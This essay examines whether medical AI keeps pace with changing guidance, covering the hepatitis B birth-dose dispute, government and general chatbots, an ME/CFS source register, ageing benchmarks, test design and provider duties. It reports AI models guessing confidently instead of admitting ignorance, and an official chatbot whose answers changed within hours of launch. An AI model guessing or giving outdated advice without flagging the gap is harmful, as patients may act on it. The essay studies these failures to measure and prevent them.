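The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and other medical groups had already sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy in Boston ruled that Kennedy's changes to the schedule and the panel probably broke the law on how agencies make decisions, according to CIDRAP's *Federal judge blocks Kennedy’s changes to childhood vaccine policy*. History of Vaccines' *When a Judge Hits Pause* describes three stays, which pause an action while a case continues. They covered the January schedule, the new panel's votes and the appointments of 13 of its 15 members.

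| Date | Event | Federal schedule on the birth dose, if the mother tests negative |
|---|---|---|
| Before 16 December 2025 | | Routine |
| 16 December 2025 | CDC adopts the new panel's advice | Individual decision |
| 5 January 2026 | Government shortens the whole schedule | Individual decision |
| 16 March 2026 | Judge stays the schedule and the votes | Routine |
| 10 August 2026 | President signs an order with a shorter list | Routine, but the order's list differs |

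A program that reverted to the 4 January schedule would get hepatitis B wrong, because the CDC had changed that advice in December. The birth dose seems to be routine again only because the judge also stayed the panel's vote on it. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) lists that vote among the disputed actions. A record with one start date and one end date can't show that the routine recommendation was in force until December, out of force for three months, and in force again from March.

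The August order comes from a higher office than the ruling and is newer, so a search tool that ranked documents by date would put it first. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) lists the hepatitis B vaccine for high-risk groups and as a shared decision between families and clinicians. But the order did not lift the stay. *Executive Order Calls For Fewer Routine Childhood Vaccines, Doctors Push Back* (Vohnoutka, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the order's legal force is unclear.

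The order also recommends replacing the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with three separate shots "once such products are domestically available". A chatbot that left out that condition would send parents looking for vaccines they can't get in the United States.

The government has appealed only the stay on appointments, and it acknowledges in *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) that the schedule from before 5 January continues whatever the outcome. If the government wins, the panel could meet and vote again. At a hearing on 6 October, one judge said he couldn't tell what authority supported the stay on appointments, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. On 5 November, the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Hepatitis B* (2026) still described the January changes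 as on hold.

The filing also makes the fair point that nobody can add a newly licensed or reformulated vaccine for influenza, COVID-19 or respiratory syncytial virus to the schedule while the panel can't act. The schedule could therefore fall behind the evidence while remaining legally current.

### The reasons on each side

The two sides disagree about whether a baby at low risk should get the hepatitis B vaccine by default, but they agree that it works. HHS's *Fact Sheet* calls it safe and effective at preventing serious liver disease in infants at risk.

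The government relies mainly on a comparison with other rich countries. According to the August order, a federal assessment found that the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any of these countries, and more than twice as many doses as some in Europe. The assessment also found that most of these countries keep vaccination rates high through education and public trust instead of mandates. The order gives parental choice as a separate reason. Officials have argued that matching these countries would help restore trust in public health, according to California Insider's *Trump Issues New Vaccine Order*.

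The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own immunization schedule, which it says is based on a continuing review of the latest data (*All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule*, 2026). The Washington State Department of Health tells clinicians that no new data raise concerns about the hepatitis B vaccine. Families could still get the downgraded vaccines through insurance, but AzPHA argues in *Issues a Preliminary Injunction* that routine status still matters because it sets the standard of care and encourages uptake.

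KFF's *The Court's Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes* (2026) reports that by March 2026, 30 states, five of them with Republican governors, had stopped using the CDC as their benchmark for some or all childhood vaccines. Some turned to outside experts, others to an older federal schedule or their own health officials. The court ruling on the federal changes did not reverse those decisions, so a state's advice may still differ from the federal schedule.

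Neither side's argument settles the medical question. Other countries' schedules show that a shorter list can work in some countries, but disease rates and access to care vary. A lack of new safety concerns is a good reason not to abandon old advice, but it doesn't prove that every low-risk newborn benefits much from an early dose. The judge ruled on how officials had made the changes, not on their scientific merit, so an AI system that cited his ruling as evidence for the birth dose would be misusing it.

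### What happens when people ask a chatbot

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Kennedy said the same day that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. Gounder found that it got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs.

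Restricting a chatbot to official sources keeps out a lot of bad advice, but it can't resolve this dispute, because the December announcement, the court-restored schedule and the August order are all official and disagree about the birth dose. The restriction also excludes the AAP, so a parent might never learn that the country's main society of pediatricians has its own schedule.

An official chatbot's answers can also change without new evidence. America.gov's chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions, according to *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the change came within hours of the launch. Those questions weren't medical, but the operator could change an answer about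 vaccines just as quickly, and a parent who asked afterwards would have no way of knowing it had changed.

There is little published evidence on general chatbots. Researchers tested five of them in February 2025, before the vaccine schedule changed, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The chatbots did best on vaccines. Epocrates reports that the researchers rated 22% of the answers to the ten vaccine questions, or 11 of 50, as problematic.

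In *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, Ross (October 2026) described a test of whether ChatGPT would give evidence-based answers or support vaccine scepticism. But measles is a poor subject for studying disputes between health authorities, because even the government's shorter list recommends vaccinating every child against it.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of chatbots on the changed schedule. The closest thing to a test on the disputed dose is a columnist's conversation with ChatGPT in PJ Media's *ChatGPT vs Newborn Hepatitis B Vaccine Skeptics* (1 February 2026). The columnist asked why doctors shouldn't test the mother and skip the vaccine if she was negative. ChatGPT answered that testing was important but not enough by itself. That was closer to the AAP's advice than to the federal schedule, which then left the choice to parents. Six weeks later,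 the same answer would have fitted the federal schedule too.

### A register of disagreements about ME/CFS

Myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), is a long-term illness in which even modest effort can make symptoms much worse. NICE recommended graded exercise therapy, a programme of fixed increases in activity, in 2007 but reversed that advice in 2021, so its 2007 guideline is outdated. NICE and IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments, also disagree about cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment. NICE's current advice rejects it as a primary treatment for ME/CFS, while IQWiG reported a short-term benefit in 2023. Both had appraised the same trial, PACE.

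In *ARCagent*, Chen (2026) built a question-answering system for this illness, with a library of 1,706 passages from ten sources. Chen also wrote a register of each source's position on four subjects they disagree about: exercise therapy, cognitive behavioural therapy, the criteria for diagnosis and the name of the disease.

When a question arrives, the system compares it with lists of trigger phrases, including everyday ones such as "can I exercise with ME/CFS". If a phrase matches, passages marked as conflicting gain 1.0 point in the search ranking. The system retrieves up to six passages, with no more than two from any source, and looks up the position each one takes in the register. If the positions differ, the system instructs the model to report both and name their sources. If they agree, it adds a note saying so. When no phrase matches, the conflicting passages lose 2.0 points, so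 that ordinary answers don't fill up with disputes. An editor can update the register, a plain text file, without retraining the model.

Chen tested the system on 1,200 questions, using Grok-4.20 as the underlying model. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, checked each answer for key points that people had listed in advance. Three medical graduate students also rated a sample of 50 answers.

| System | Questions about conflicts | All questions | Students' ratings |
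|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 alone | 87.6 | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| Grok-4.20, simpler retrieval | 86.2 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| Grok-4.20 with ARCagent | 92.5 | 95.3 | 93.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 90.4 | 89.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 89.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

The simpler retrieval made Grok slightly worse on questions about conflicts between sources, while the full system raised Grok's score by almost five points. This suggests that telling a model where sources disagree helps more than just giving it the sources. But ARCagent's lead over Claude on these questions was only 2.1 points, which could be due to chance if the eight question categories were about equal in size. The students rated ARCagent slightly below Grok alone, so its overall advantage may reflect the automatic scoring more than better answers.

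Chen's main example also overstates the difference. The text describes Grok as treating graded exercise as an established therapy, but the printed answer rejects it and cites NICE. Grok did leave out the German report.

A register can only report disagreements that someone has entered correctly. Chen says the US Institute of Medicine's 2015 diagnostic criteria require cognitive impairment. They actually accept either cognitive impairment or symptoms that get worse on standing, so a system that followed Chen's description could wrongly tell a patient that she didn't qualify. If the trigger lists don't cover a patient's wording, the penalty for conflicting passages also makes the system less likely to find the passages that would reveal the dispute.

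A register of American vaccine advice would need to record when and where each position applies. Its entry for the birth dose would have changed in December 2025 and again in March 2026, and would need a separate line for each state that sets its own advice.

### Four policies and one newborn

Suppose a woman in New York who is due next week asks a chatbot in December 2026 whether her baby needs the hepatitis B vaccine at birth. The chatbot should first ask whether she has tested negative for the virus, because the December 2025 change covered only babies whose mothers had. If she tested positive, the dispute doesn't apply and her baby needs the vaccine promptly.

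If she tested negative, a chatbot that followed the official body would tell her to have the baby vaccinated at birth, as the restored schedule recommends. The best argument for this approach is that officials are accountable to courts and voters, while nobody chose an AI company to set vaccine policy. But on 1 March the same chatbot would have told her to decide for herself, and on 1 April it would have told her to vaccinate, although nothing about the virus or the vaccine had changed. It would also need a rule for choosing between the CDC's schedule and the President's order.

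Following the weight of evidence would avoid those reversals, because a judge's stay doesn't change a baby's risk of infection. It would probably lead to the same advice, with an explanation that the benefit is smaller when the mother tests negative. But somebody has to weigh the evidence, and specialists at NICE and IQWiG drew different conclusions from the same trial. Deciding how small a benefit justifies a routine injection also depends partly on values, and a developer who built an answer into a model would be setting policy without public scrutiny.

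Presenting both positions is more open, and it lets the woman see that her doctor and a government website may disagree for reasons she can judge. It can also leave her with no idea what to do. If the chatbot gave every dissenting view equal space, it could make the evidence for a well-supported vaccine look evenly split. The policy works better if the chatbot presents only the views of recognised authorities and explains what they disagree about, which here is the value of an early dose for a baby at low risk.

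Asking where she lives helps with practical matters. New York still requires hepatitis B vaccination for school, according to Hep Free NYC's *Hep B Vaccination Recommendations* (2026), so skipping the birth dose would probably only postpone the vaccine. For an ME/CFS patient, location can also indicate whether her clinic is likely to follow NICE or a German body. But a baby's risk of infection doesn't change at a state line, and a chatbot that gave only the local rule could tell two families with identical risks to do different things without explaining why.

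The policies conflict less once the chatbot separates the rules from what would be good for the baby. It could tell the woman that the federal schedule now in force and the AAP both recommend the dose for all newborns, and that the White House and Kennedy's department would leave the decision to her and her doctor because she tested negative. It should ask whether anyone in the household has the virus, since HHS itself counts that as a risk factor, and mention the school requirement. It should also date the answer, because the panel could vote again on the birth dose if the appeals court lets it meet.

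## How to test whether medical AI is up to date

Most tests of medical AI compare an answer with a cited source or an answer key. If the source or key is out of date, an AI that repeats old advice passes, and one that gives the new advice may fail.

### What a citation check misses

A citation check tests whether the source exists and supports the sentence that cites it. If the 62-year-old patient at raised cardiovascular risk asks in December 2026 whether to start aspirin, the AI could answer in four ways.

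| | Current | Not current |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "The Task Force recommends against starting", citing its 2022 statement | "The Task Force leaves the decision to you", citing its 2016 statement |
| Not grounded | "The Task Force recommends against starting", citing its 2016 statement | "The Task Force recommends that you start", citing its 2022 statement |

The check passes both answers in the top row, including the outdated one. It fails both in the bottom row, including one that gives the patient the right advice but the wrong link.

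A more thorough check has the same weakness. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a claim-by-claim audit against four European cardiology guidelines. Half of its 160 questions are about a 2025 guideline on heart valve disease. Another ten are about a 2021 guideline on prevention, included as a control because models are more likely to have learned it in training. Answers grounded in this fixed library are current as long as all four guidelines are. Once the European Society of Cardiology replaces one of them, the audit will pass outdated answers until someone updates the library.

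An answer that several models agree on is no safer to trust, because the models learned from much of the same text. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) compared 12 models on 3,076 medical questions, most of them from exams. On 107 questions, all 12 models gave answers that differed from the key, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same answer. Some of the keys were probably wrong, but the models may also have shared mistakes. A majority vote of all 12 scored 88.0%, no better than the best single model's 88.3%.

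### How exams and their answer keys age

MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams, dates from 2021, so a model that had learned no medicine since then could in principle get every question right. The best models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in September 2026 scored 94.7% on its American questions, but that score doesn't show whether they know the Task Force's current aspirin grades, issued in April 2022.

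The format also makes the test easier than a conversation with a patient. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices from questions in three exam collections, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. (Part of that drop may be unfair to the models, since a question that begins "Which of the following" can be hard to answer without the list.)

Some exam questions have faulty answer keys, but audits seldom look for keys that have become outdated. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), at least three raters reviewed each MedQA question for missing information, wrong keys and ambiguity. They had no separate category for outdated keys, so they would have counted any they noticed as ordinary errors.

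Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 answer keys, and 125 of its objections stood after a second review. Of those 125 keys, only three were outdated, while 22 were wrong, 37 had a defensible alternative answer and 63 were ambiguous.

Outdated answer keys may well be rare in licensing exams, which test a lot of settled knowledge. But the audit mostly covered questions where they were least likely to occur. Of the 612 questions audited, 552 were selected because all the models had missed them or the leading models disagreed. If a key is outdated and the models learned the same old advice, their answers all match the key and the question looks easy. The audit covered 60 of the 1,448 questions that every model was marked as answering correctly. It found no faults in those 60, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, or some 70 outdated keys.

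Answer keys go out of date much faster in some branches of medicine than in others. Huang and colleagues had experts check parts of MedGUIDE, a test built from 2024 versions of American cancer guidelines. About two years later, 92.2% of the liver cancer answers still agreed with the latest guideline, but only 43.8% of the answers on the most common type of lung cancer did. At a constant rate, half the lung cancer answers would be out of date after about 20 months, and half the liver cancer answers after about 17 years.

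An outdated answer key can make an improved model look worse. After Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on current guidelines, its score fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on the old lung cancer questions but rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on lung cancer staging cases with current answers. The two sets test different skills, but anyone who had only the old one would have concluded that the training did harm.

High scores on an outdated answer key should also cause concern. GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% on the old lung cancer questions, although only 43.8% of the keyed answers still agreed with the guideline. At least 38% of its answers were therefore marked correct but no longer agreed with the guideline. Some of those may have been the best option, if the choices didn't include the new advice.

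Some developers keep adding new questions to their tests. *LiveClin* (2026) uses recent patient cases, partly because changes in medical knowledge quickly make fixed tests obsolete. *LiveMedBench* (2026) turns online medical discussions into cases, and found that 38 models did worse on cases from after their training cutoffs. Outdated knowledge could explain this, but the models may also have memorised the older cases. New cases also don't necessarily test new advice, because the correct answer may not have changed in decades.

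### General models against clinical tools

*General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The study used 500 MedQA questions, 500 items from HealthBench (a set of realistic health conversations) and 100 real questions from physicians. Twelve American clinicians judged the answers to the physicians' questions without knowing which system had written them.

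The general models did better than the clinical tools in all three parts. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on MedQA, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On HealthBench, GPT scored 88.0%, while the two clinical tools scored just over 60%. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and said their methods had "irredeemable" flaws, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*.

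None of the study's three parts was designed to test whether answers were up to date. A clinician might have marked down an outdated answer to one of the real questions, but only if she knew the advice had changed. The clinical tools look up medical references, so any advantage they have would probably be greatest on recently changed advice, which MedQA doesn't cover. The study therefore can't show whether the general models or the clinical tools are more up to date.

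An earlier version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The journal version replaced all three with newer models but still used the MedQA benchmark.

### Whether benchmark standards cover dates

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 56 medical benchmarks against MedCheck, their list of 46 criteria for building and maintaining such tests. A language model proposed a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, and three researchers corrected the scores. By these scores, 45 benchmarks had no clear maintenance plan, 49 did nothing about test questions leaking into training text, and 51 didn't test whether a model can express uncertainty.

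MedCheck includes little about dates. One criterion calls for a plan for updates and version control, because medical knowledge keeps changing. Another gives the period of data collection as an example of what developers should disclose about their sources. No criterion covers the dates between which each answer was correct, or a recent check that it still is.

The paper's worked example scores a benchmark of licensing exam questions that, judging by the description, is MedQA. The benchmark gets full marks for the quality of its answers because they come from official exams, so an answer that was right in 2021 but is now outdated wouldn't lower that score. It gets one mark out of two for updates because its developers keep it on the software site GitHub but have no clear plan to revise it.

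### Naming the guideline and its year

CPGBench comes closer to testing how models use guidelines. Tan, Dai and colleagues extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines (*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, 2026). For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a clinician gives a patient that advice.

The researchers then tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025. In one test, they showed each model the whole conversation and asked it to pick out any recommendations and name the guidelines they came from. In another, they cut the conversation off just before the clinician gave the advice and had the model reply instead. GPT-4o judged whether the reply contained the recommendation.

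| Model | Picked out the recommendation | Named the guideline | Gave the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

The eight models picked out the recommendation 71–90% of the time, named the guideline 4–30% of the time and gave the advice 22–63% of the time. The first task is the easiest because the recommendation appears in the conversation. The advice scores probably understate how often the models were safe, since a sensible reply might ask the patient another question before giving advice. Still, on the 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could quickly cause severe harm, every model gave the right advice less often than it did overall.

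Models scored low on naming the guideline, and that omission makes outdated advice harder to catch. A patient who reads "according to the Task Force's 2016 statement" can look it up and find that a 2022 statement replaced it. If she reads only "experts recommend", she has nothing to look up. The year matters because successive editions often have almost the same title, as the two aspirin statements do. CPGBench scored the title but not the year, so a model could get credit without showing which edition it was using.

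CPGBench may also mark current advice as wrong, because some of its "correct" recommendations are probably out of date. Tan and colleagues included guidelines from as far back as 2015. They tried to exclude any that a website had marked as archived, but kept those with no stated status.

Following a new guideline does not prove that a model has learned anything new. The researchers read 20 cases in which GPT-4o seemed to follow guidelines published after its release. Some of the guidelines repeated older advice, such as the recommendation that nearly everyone aged six months or over get a yearly flu vaccine. Others called for general tact more than medical knowledge. In one case, the guideline recommended a particular drug, tebentafusp, for a cancer of the eye, and the judge was too lenient in giving GPT-4o credit for mentioning "immunotherapy".

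### Testing whether a model admits ignorance

A model that lacks the latest advice can still be safe if its answers acknowledge the gap. Tests that give no credit for declining to answer encourage guessing, because a guess is sometimes right. One remedy, proposed in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) for a test of medical calculations, is to keep the questions that lack the information needed to answer them and make "not available" the correct answer.

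Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that isn't specifically medical. If a model gives W wrong answers and declines A questions, its guessing rate is

W / (W + A).

Artificial Analysis (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort had a guessing rate of 59%. In the firm's October tests, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, then of the other 30, a model with a 59% rate would answer about 18 wrongly and decline 12, while a model with a 4% rate would answer about one wrongly and decline 29.

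These rates may not carry over to outdated advice. A model may have some internal sign that it never learned an obscure fact. But if the 2016 aspirin grades appeared thousands of times in its training data, it has a ready answer and may have no sign that the answer is outdated. A medical test should therefore compare how often a model expresses doubt about advice that has changed with how often it does so about advice that hasn't.

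### What a sound test would contain

Guan and colleagues point out that most tests of medical AI don't account for changes in medical knowledge. Their TempoMed-Bench is a better model for future tests than DriftMedQA or MedChangeQA, but no published test seems to cover the whole problem. A fuller test would include questions like these.

| Question | Right answer | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
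| Should a 62-year-old at raised risk start aspirin? | No, according to the Task Force | Old advice in the weights |
| The same question, with the 2016 statement, the 2022 statement or both | No, each time | Following an obsolete document |
| What stage is this lung cancer on 31 December 2024, and on 1 January 2025? | IIIA, then IIIB | Ignoring the date |
| When should this patient with treated liver cancer and clear tests have them again? | In six months, under both the old and new guideline | Changing advice that still holds |
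| Does this retracted trial show that the drug works? What about this sound one? | Warn about the first only | Missed retractions and false alarms |
| What did the Task Force advise a 62-year-old at raised risk in 2018? | To decide individually | Loss of past advice |
| Has the Task Force changed its aspirin advice this week? (No search allowed) | It can't tell without checking | Guessing |

The lung cancer question comes from a case that Huang and colleagues describe, in which the patient has a 3.5 cm tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the chest. Staging rules that took effect on 1 January 2025 moved such cancers from stage IIIA to IIIB. The new stage makes chemotherapy with radiation a more likely choice than surgery, so a model that used the old rules could lead to an operation that might not help her. Asking about both dates repeats Ahmed and colleagues' design,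 which used fixed evidence, but here the model would have to identify when the rules changed.

The liver cancer question is a control because the guideline revision changed the definition of people at high risk but not the follow-up for this patient. Without such controls, a model could score well by always answering that old advice has changed. Tests on retracted papers need controls too, and the 20 sound papers Yao and colleagues used were too few. If a model raised no false alarms on 300 sound papers, its false-alarm rate would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

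The test should use medical advice that changed in official revisions with known dates. Complete reversals are the easiest to grade, but the test also needs to include downgraded recommendations, changed doses and recommendations that a panel dropped without comment. Questions should be worded as a patient would ask them, without answer choices and usually without mentioning a medical society or year. Graders would need precise criteria, such as the dose or the strength of the advice, so that they don't accept "immunotherapy" when the correct answer is a specific drug.

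#### Dated keys and separate scores

Each answer key should record which authority issued the advice, when it took effect and ended, and when someone last checked it. The marker would then use the answer that was valid on the date in the question. Where recognised authorities disagree, the key would list each position, and a full answer would have to mention them.

Testers should count current, outdated, otherwise wrong and declined answers separately, because a single accuracy figure hides the differences. They should also report how the share of outdated answers varies with how long ago the change happened, because missing a revision from last week is easier to excuse than missing one from 2022.

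A test that concentrates on changed advice would produce a much higher rate of outdated answers than ordinary use. If a fifth of patients' questions concern advice that has changed, and the AI gives outdated answers to 10% of those, 2% of all its answers to patients are outdated.

#### Keeping the test current

Some test questions should stay private, because a model that has memorised a question may also have memorised its old answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the hidden question, and the best model succeeded 26.8% of the time. It may have inferred some of those questions from distinctive choices rather than memorised them.

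After a major guideline change, the testers would update the affected answer keys and rerun the test. *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025) describes a test generated from a structured version of a guideline, and criticises patient vignettes and conversations because developers can't regenerate them when guidelines change. With a structured version, testers could replace only the questions about a revised dose. They would also have to record exactly which model they tested and when, because providers can change a model without announcing it. They should rerun the test after those changes too.

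### How many questions it takes

Suppose one AI gives outdated advice on 5% of questions about changed recommendations, and another on 10%. A common standard is to use enough questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. If the two systems answer separate sets of questions, each needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

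The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error limits, and p₁ and p₂ are the outdated rates. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.10,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 431.

Giving both systems the same questions can reduce the number needed. If the better system fails only on questions that the worse one also fails, about 155 are enough. If their failures are unrelated, the test still needs about 440. Testers won't know in advance how much the failures overlap, so they should plan for the larger number.

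Several questions from one guideline tell less than the same number from different guidelines, because a model that missed the revision may get them all wrong. If each guideline supplies m questions and the correlation between their results is r, the number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

If the test asks five questions per guideline and the correlation between answers on the same guideline is 0.2, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1.8, from 431 to about 776, drawn from about 155 guidelines. Asking the same question ten times would show how consistent a model's answers are, but it wouldn't substitute for asking ten different questions.

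Ahmed and colleagues' set of 87 medical reversals is large enough to show the very high failure rates they found but too small for this comparison. An AI that gave four outdated answers out of 87 would have a measured rate of 4.6%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

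## Who should notice a change and correct the advice

A good test can show that a medical AI gives outdated advice, but someone still has to correct it, preferably before a patient acts on it. Health authorities could announce changes more clearly, and doctors and patients could check more often. But the case for a duty is strongest for the provider, the company that offers the AI's answers to users.

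### The argument for a duty

The argument has four factual premises and a moral one.

1. The authority announced the change publicly.
2. The provider could have detected it at a reasonable cost.
3. The user could not easily have detected it.
4. Acting on the old advice could foreseeably harm someone.
5. Anyone who can prevent a foreseeable harm at a reasonable cost, when the person at risk can't, ought to do so.

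If all five hold, the provider ought to have corrected the advice. They hold well for aspirin, but not for every change.

The Task Force published its 2022 grades on its own website. It received the later result from the Women's Health Study privately, so no provider could have known about that result before the Task Force cited it. The DECREASE trials are an intermediate case, because Erasmus had made its findings public but no journal had retracted the two main papers. A fair duty would cover final decisions by recognised authorities, formal retractions and the most serious public findings of misconduct.

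The developer of a tool with a fixed library can detect changes most easily, because it already has a list of documents to watch. The provider of a general chatbot has to choose which authorities to follow. It can't follow all of them, but it should at least follow the main American panel on preventive care.

The 62-year-old patient sees a fluent answer with a working link. She could search for a newer statement, but nothing in the answer suggests she needs to. If she had to search every time, the AI would save her little work.

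The harm depends on how many people ask. The expected number of extra injuries a year is

n × o × s × h,

where n is the number of people who ask, o the share who get the old advice, s the share of those who act on it, and h the chance that acting on it causes a serious injury. Suppose a million people in their sixties ask a chatbot about starting aspirin, 10% get the old advice, 5% of those start because of it, and one in 1,000 has a major bleed as a result. These invented figures give five extra bleeds a year, partly offset by heart attacks prevented. A hospital tool with 10,000 such questions would cause one every 20 years. Finding the change costs about the same in both cases, so the argument is stronger for the large chatbot, which regulators are less likely to treat as a medical product.

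### Objections and replies

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that making rules too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

Keeping up with guideline changes looks manageable, however. Guan and colleagues' collection has 3,411 guideline histories. If panels revise each guideline every five years, that makes about 680 revisions a year. Revisions in Zeng and colleagues' data averaged about 4.5 clinical changes each, which would mean roughly 3,100 changes a year. If each change took an expert two hours, three or four people could do the job. The collection is incomplete, and correcting a model is harder than spotting a change, so the actual workload could be several times larger. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still afford it.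 A hospital with its own small tool might not, unless providers shared a register.

A system that reacted to every edited guideline would raise false alarms and withdraw sound answers. Someone who needs aspirin after a heart attack might stop taking it because of a mistaken alert. Software can look for possible changes, but a qualified person should confirm each one before the system's answers change.

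A provider that fears blame for old advice might also change its AI's advice as soon as one new trial appears. Tying the duty to update to an authority's final decision would avoid this, and the AI could still mention the trial. When a study is retracted, the provider should immediately stop using it as evidence. The drawback of waiting for the authority is that an AI would keep reporting discredited advice until the authority changed it, as with the European recommendation on beta-blockers, though the AI could also report the doubts.

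Providers can also reply that the doctor makes the final decision and should know the guidelines, but someone alone at home with a chatbot has no doctor to check the answer. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes the view that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an answer less directive, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics.

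### Why a doctor may miss the same change

A doctor's review of AI advice works best when the doctor and the AI make different mistakes. But both may rely on the same outdated advice, because an obscure revision rarely appears in training text and a busy doctor can easily miss it.

Suppose 100 recommendations have changed, 80 with wide publicity and 20 without. The AI still gives the old advice on two of the well-publicised ones and eight of the obscure ones. A doctor hasn't heard about 20 of the changes. If those gaps were spread evenly, she would miss two of the AI's ten errors. But suppose that eight of her gaps are among the well-publicised changes and 12 are among the obscure ones. She would then miss, on average,

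2 × 8/80 + 8 × 12/20 = 5

of the ten. The review would stop half of the errors instead of four fifths, although the doctor knows just as much in both cases.

She may also defer to the AI on changes she does know about. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the FDA, Faruq and Deoras (2026) describe automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the software didn't prompt them. Failing to act matters because almost a third of the changes that Zeng and colleagues found were new recommendations. An outdated AI doesn't mention these, so the doctor sees no wrong advice to reject.

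No published study seems to have measured how often clinicians catch outdated AI advice. The closest evidence is about other kinds of error. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists. The radiologists could see from the image that a suggestion was wrong, but a doctor who checks old advice against the old guideline will find that the two agree.

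The tool could help the reviewer by showing, next to each answer, the date of the guideline, the date when someone last looked for a newer one, and any recent change. The provider could also add known outdated answers to the review without telling the doctors, and count how many they catch.

### What the rules require

No American, European or British rule described here sets a deadline for correcting an AI's answers after a guideline changes.

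| Rule or document | Does it cover general chatbots? | Must the provider update when a guideline changes? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support, January 2026 | Only functions with a medical purpose | No explicit duty |
| FDA guidance on planned changes, August 2025 | Only regulated devices | No, but it makes updates easier |
| FDA discussion paper, August 2026 | Leaves this open | No, it has no legal force |
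| EU Medical Device Regulation | Only with a medical purpose | Must monitor and act on risks, with no specific deadline |
| EU AI Act | Partly, but not usually its high-risk rules | No specific duty |
| UK device rules | Only with a medical purpose | Must monitor and act on risks, with no specific deadline |
| NICE evidence standards | If the NHS assesses the product | Asks for regular review, but is not law |

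#### United States

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some software for health professionals in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which. Exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as guidelines, support a professional's decision without directing it, and let the professional review the basis for its recommendations.

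A tool that shows a doctor the Task Force's aspirin advice, with its source, could fall outside the definition of a device. A tool that shows patients the same advice would meet that definition, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some patient software.

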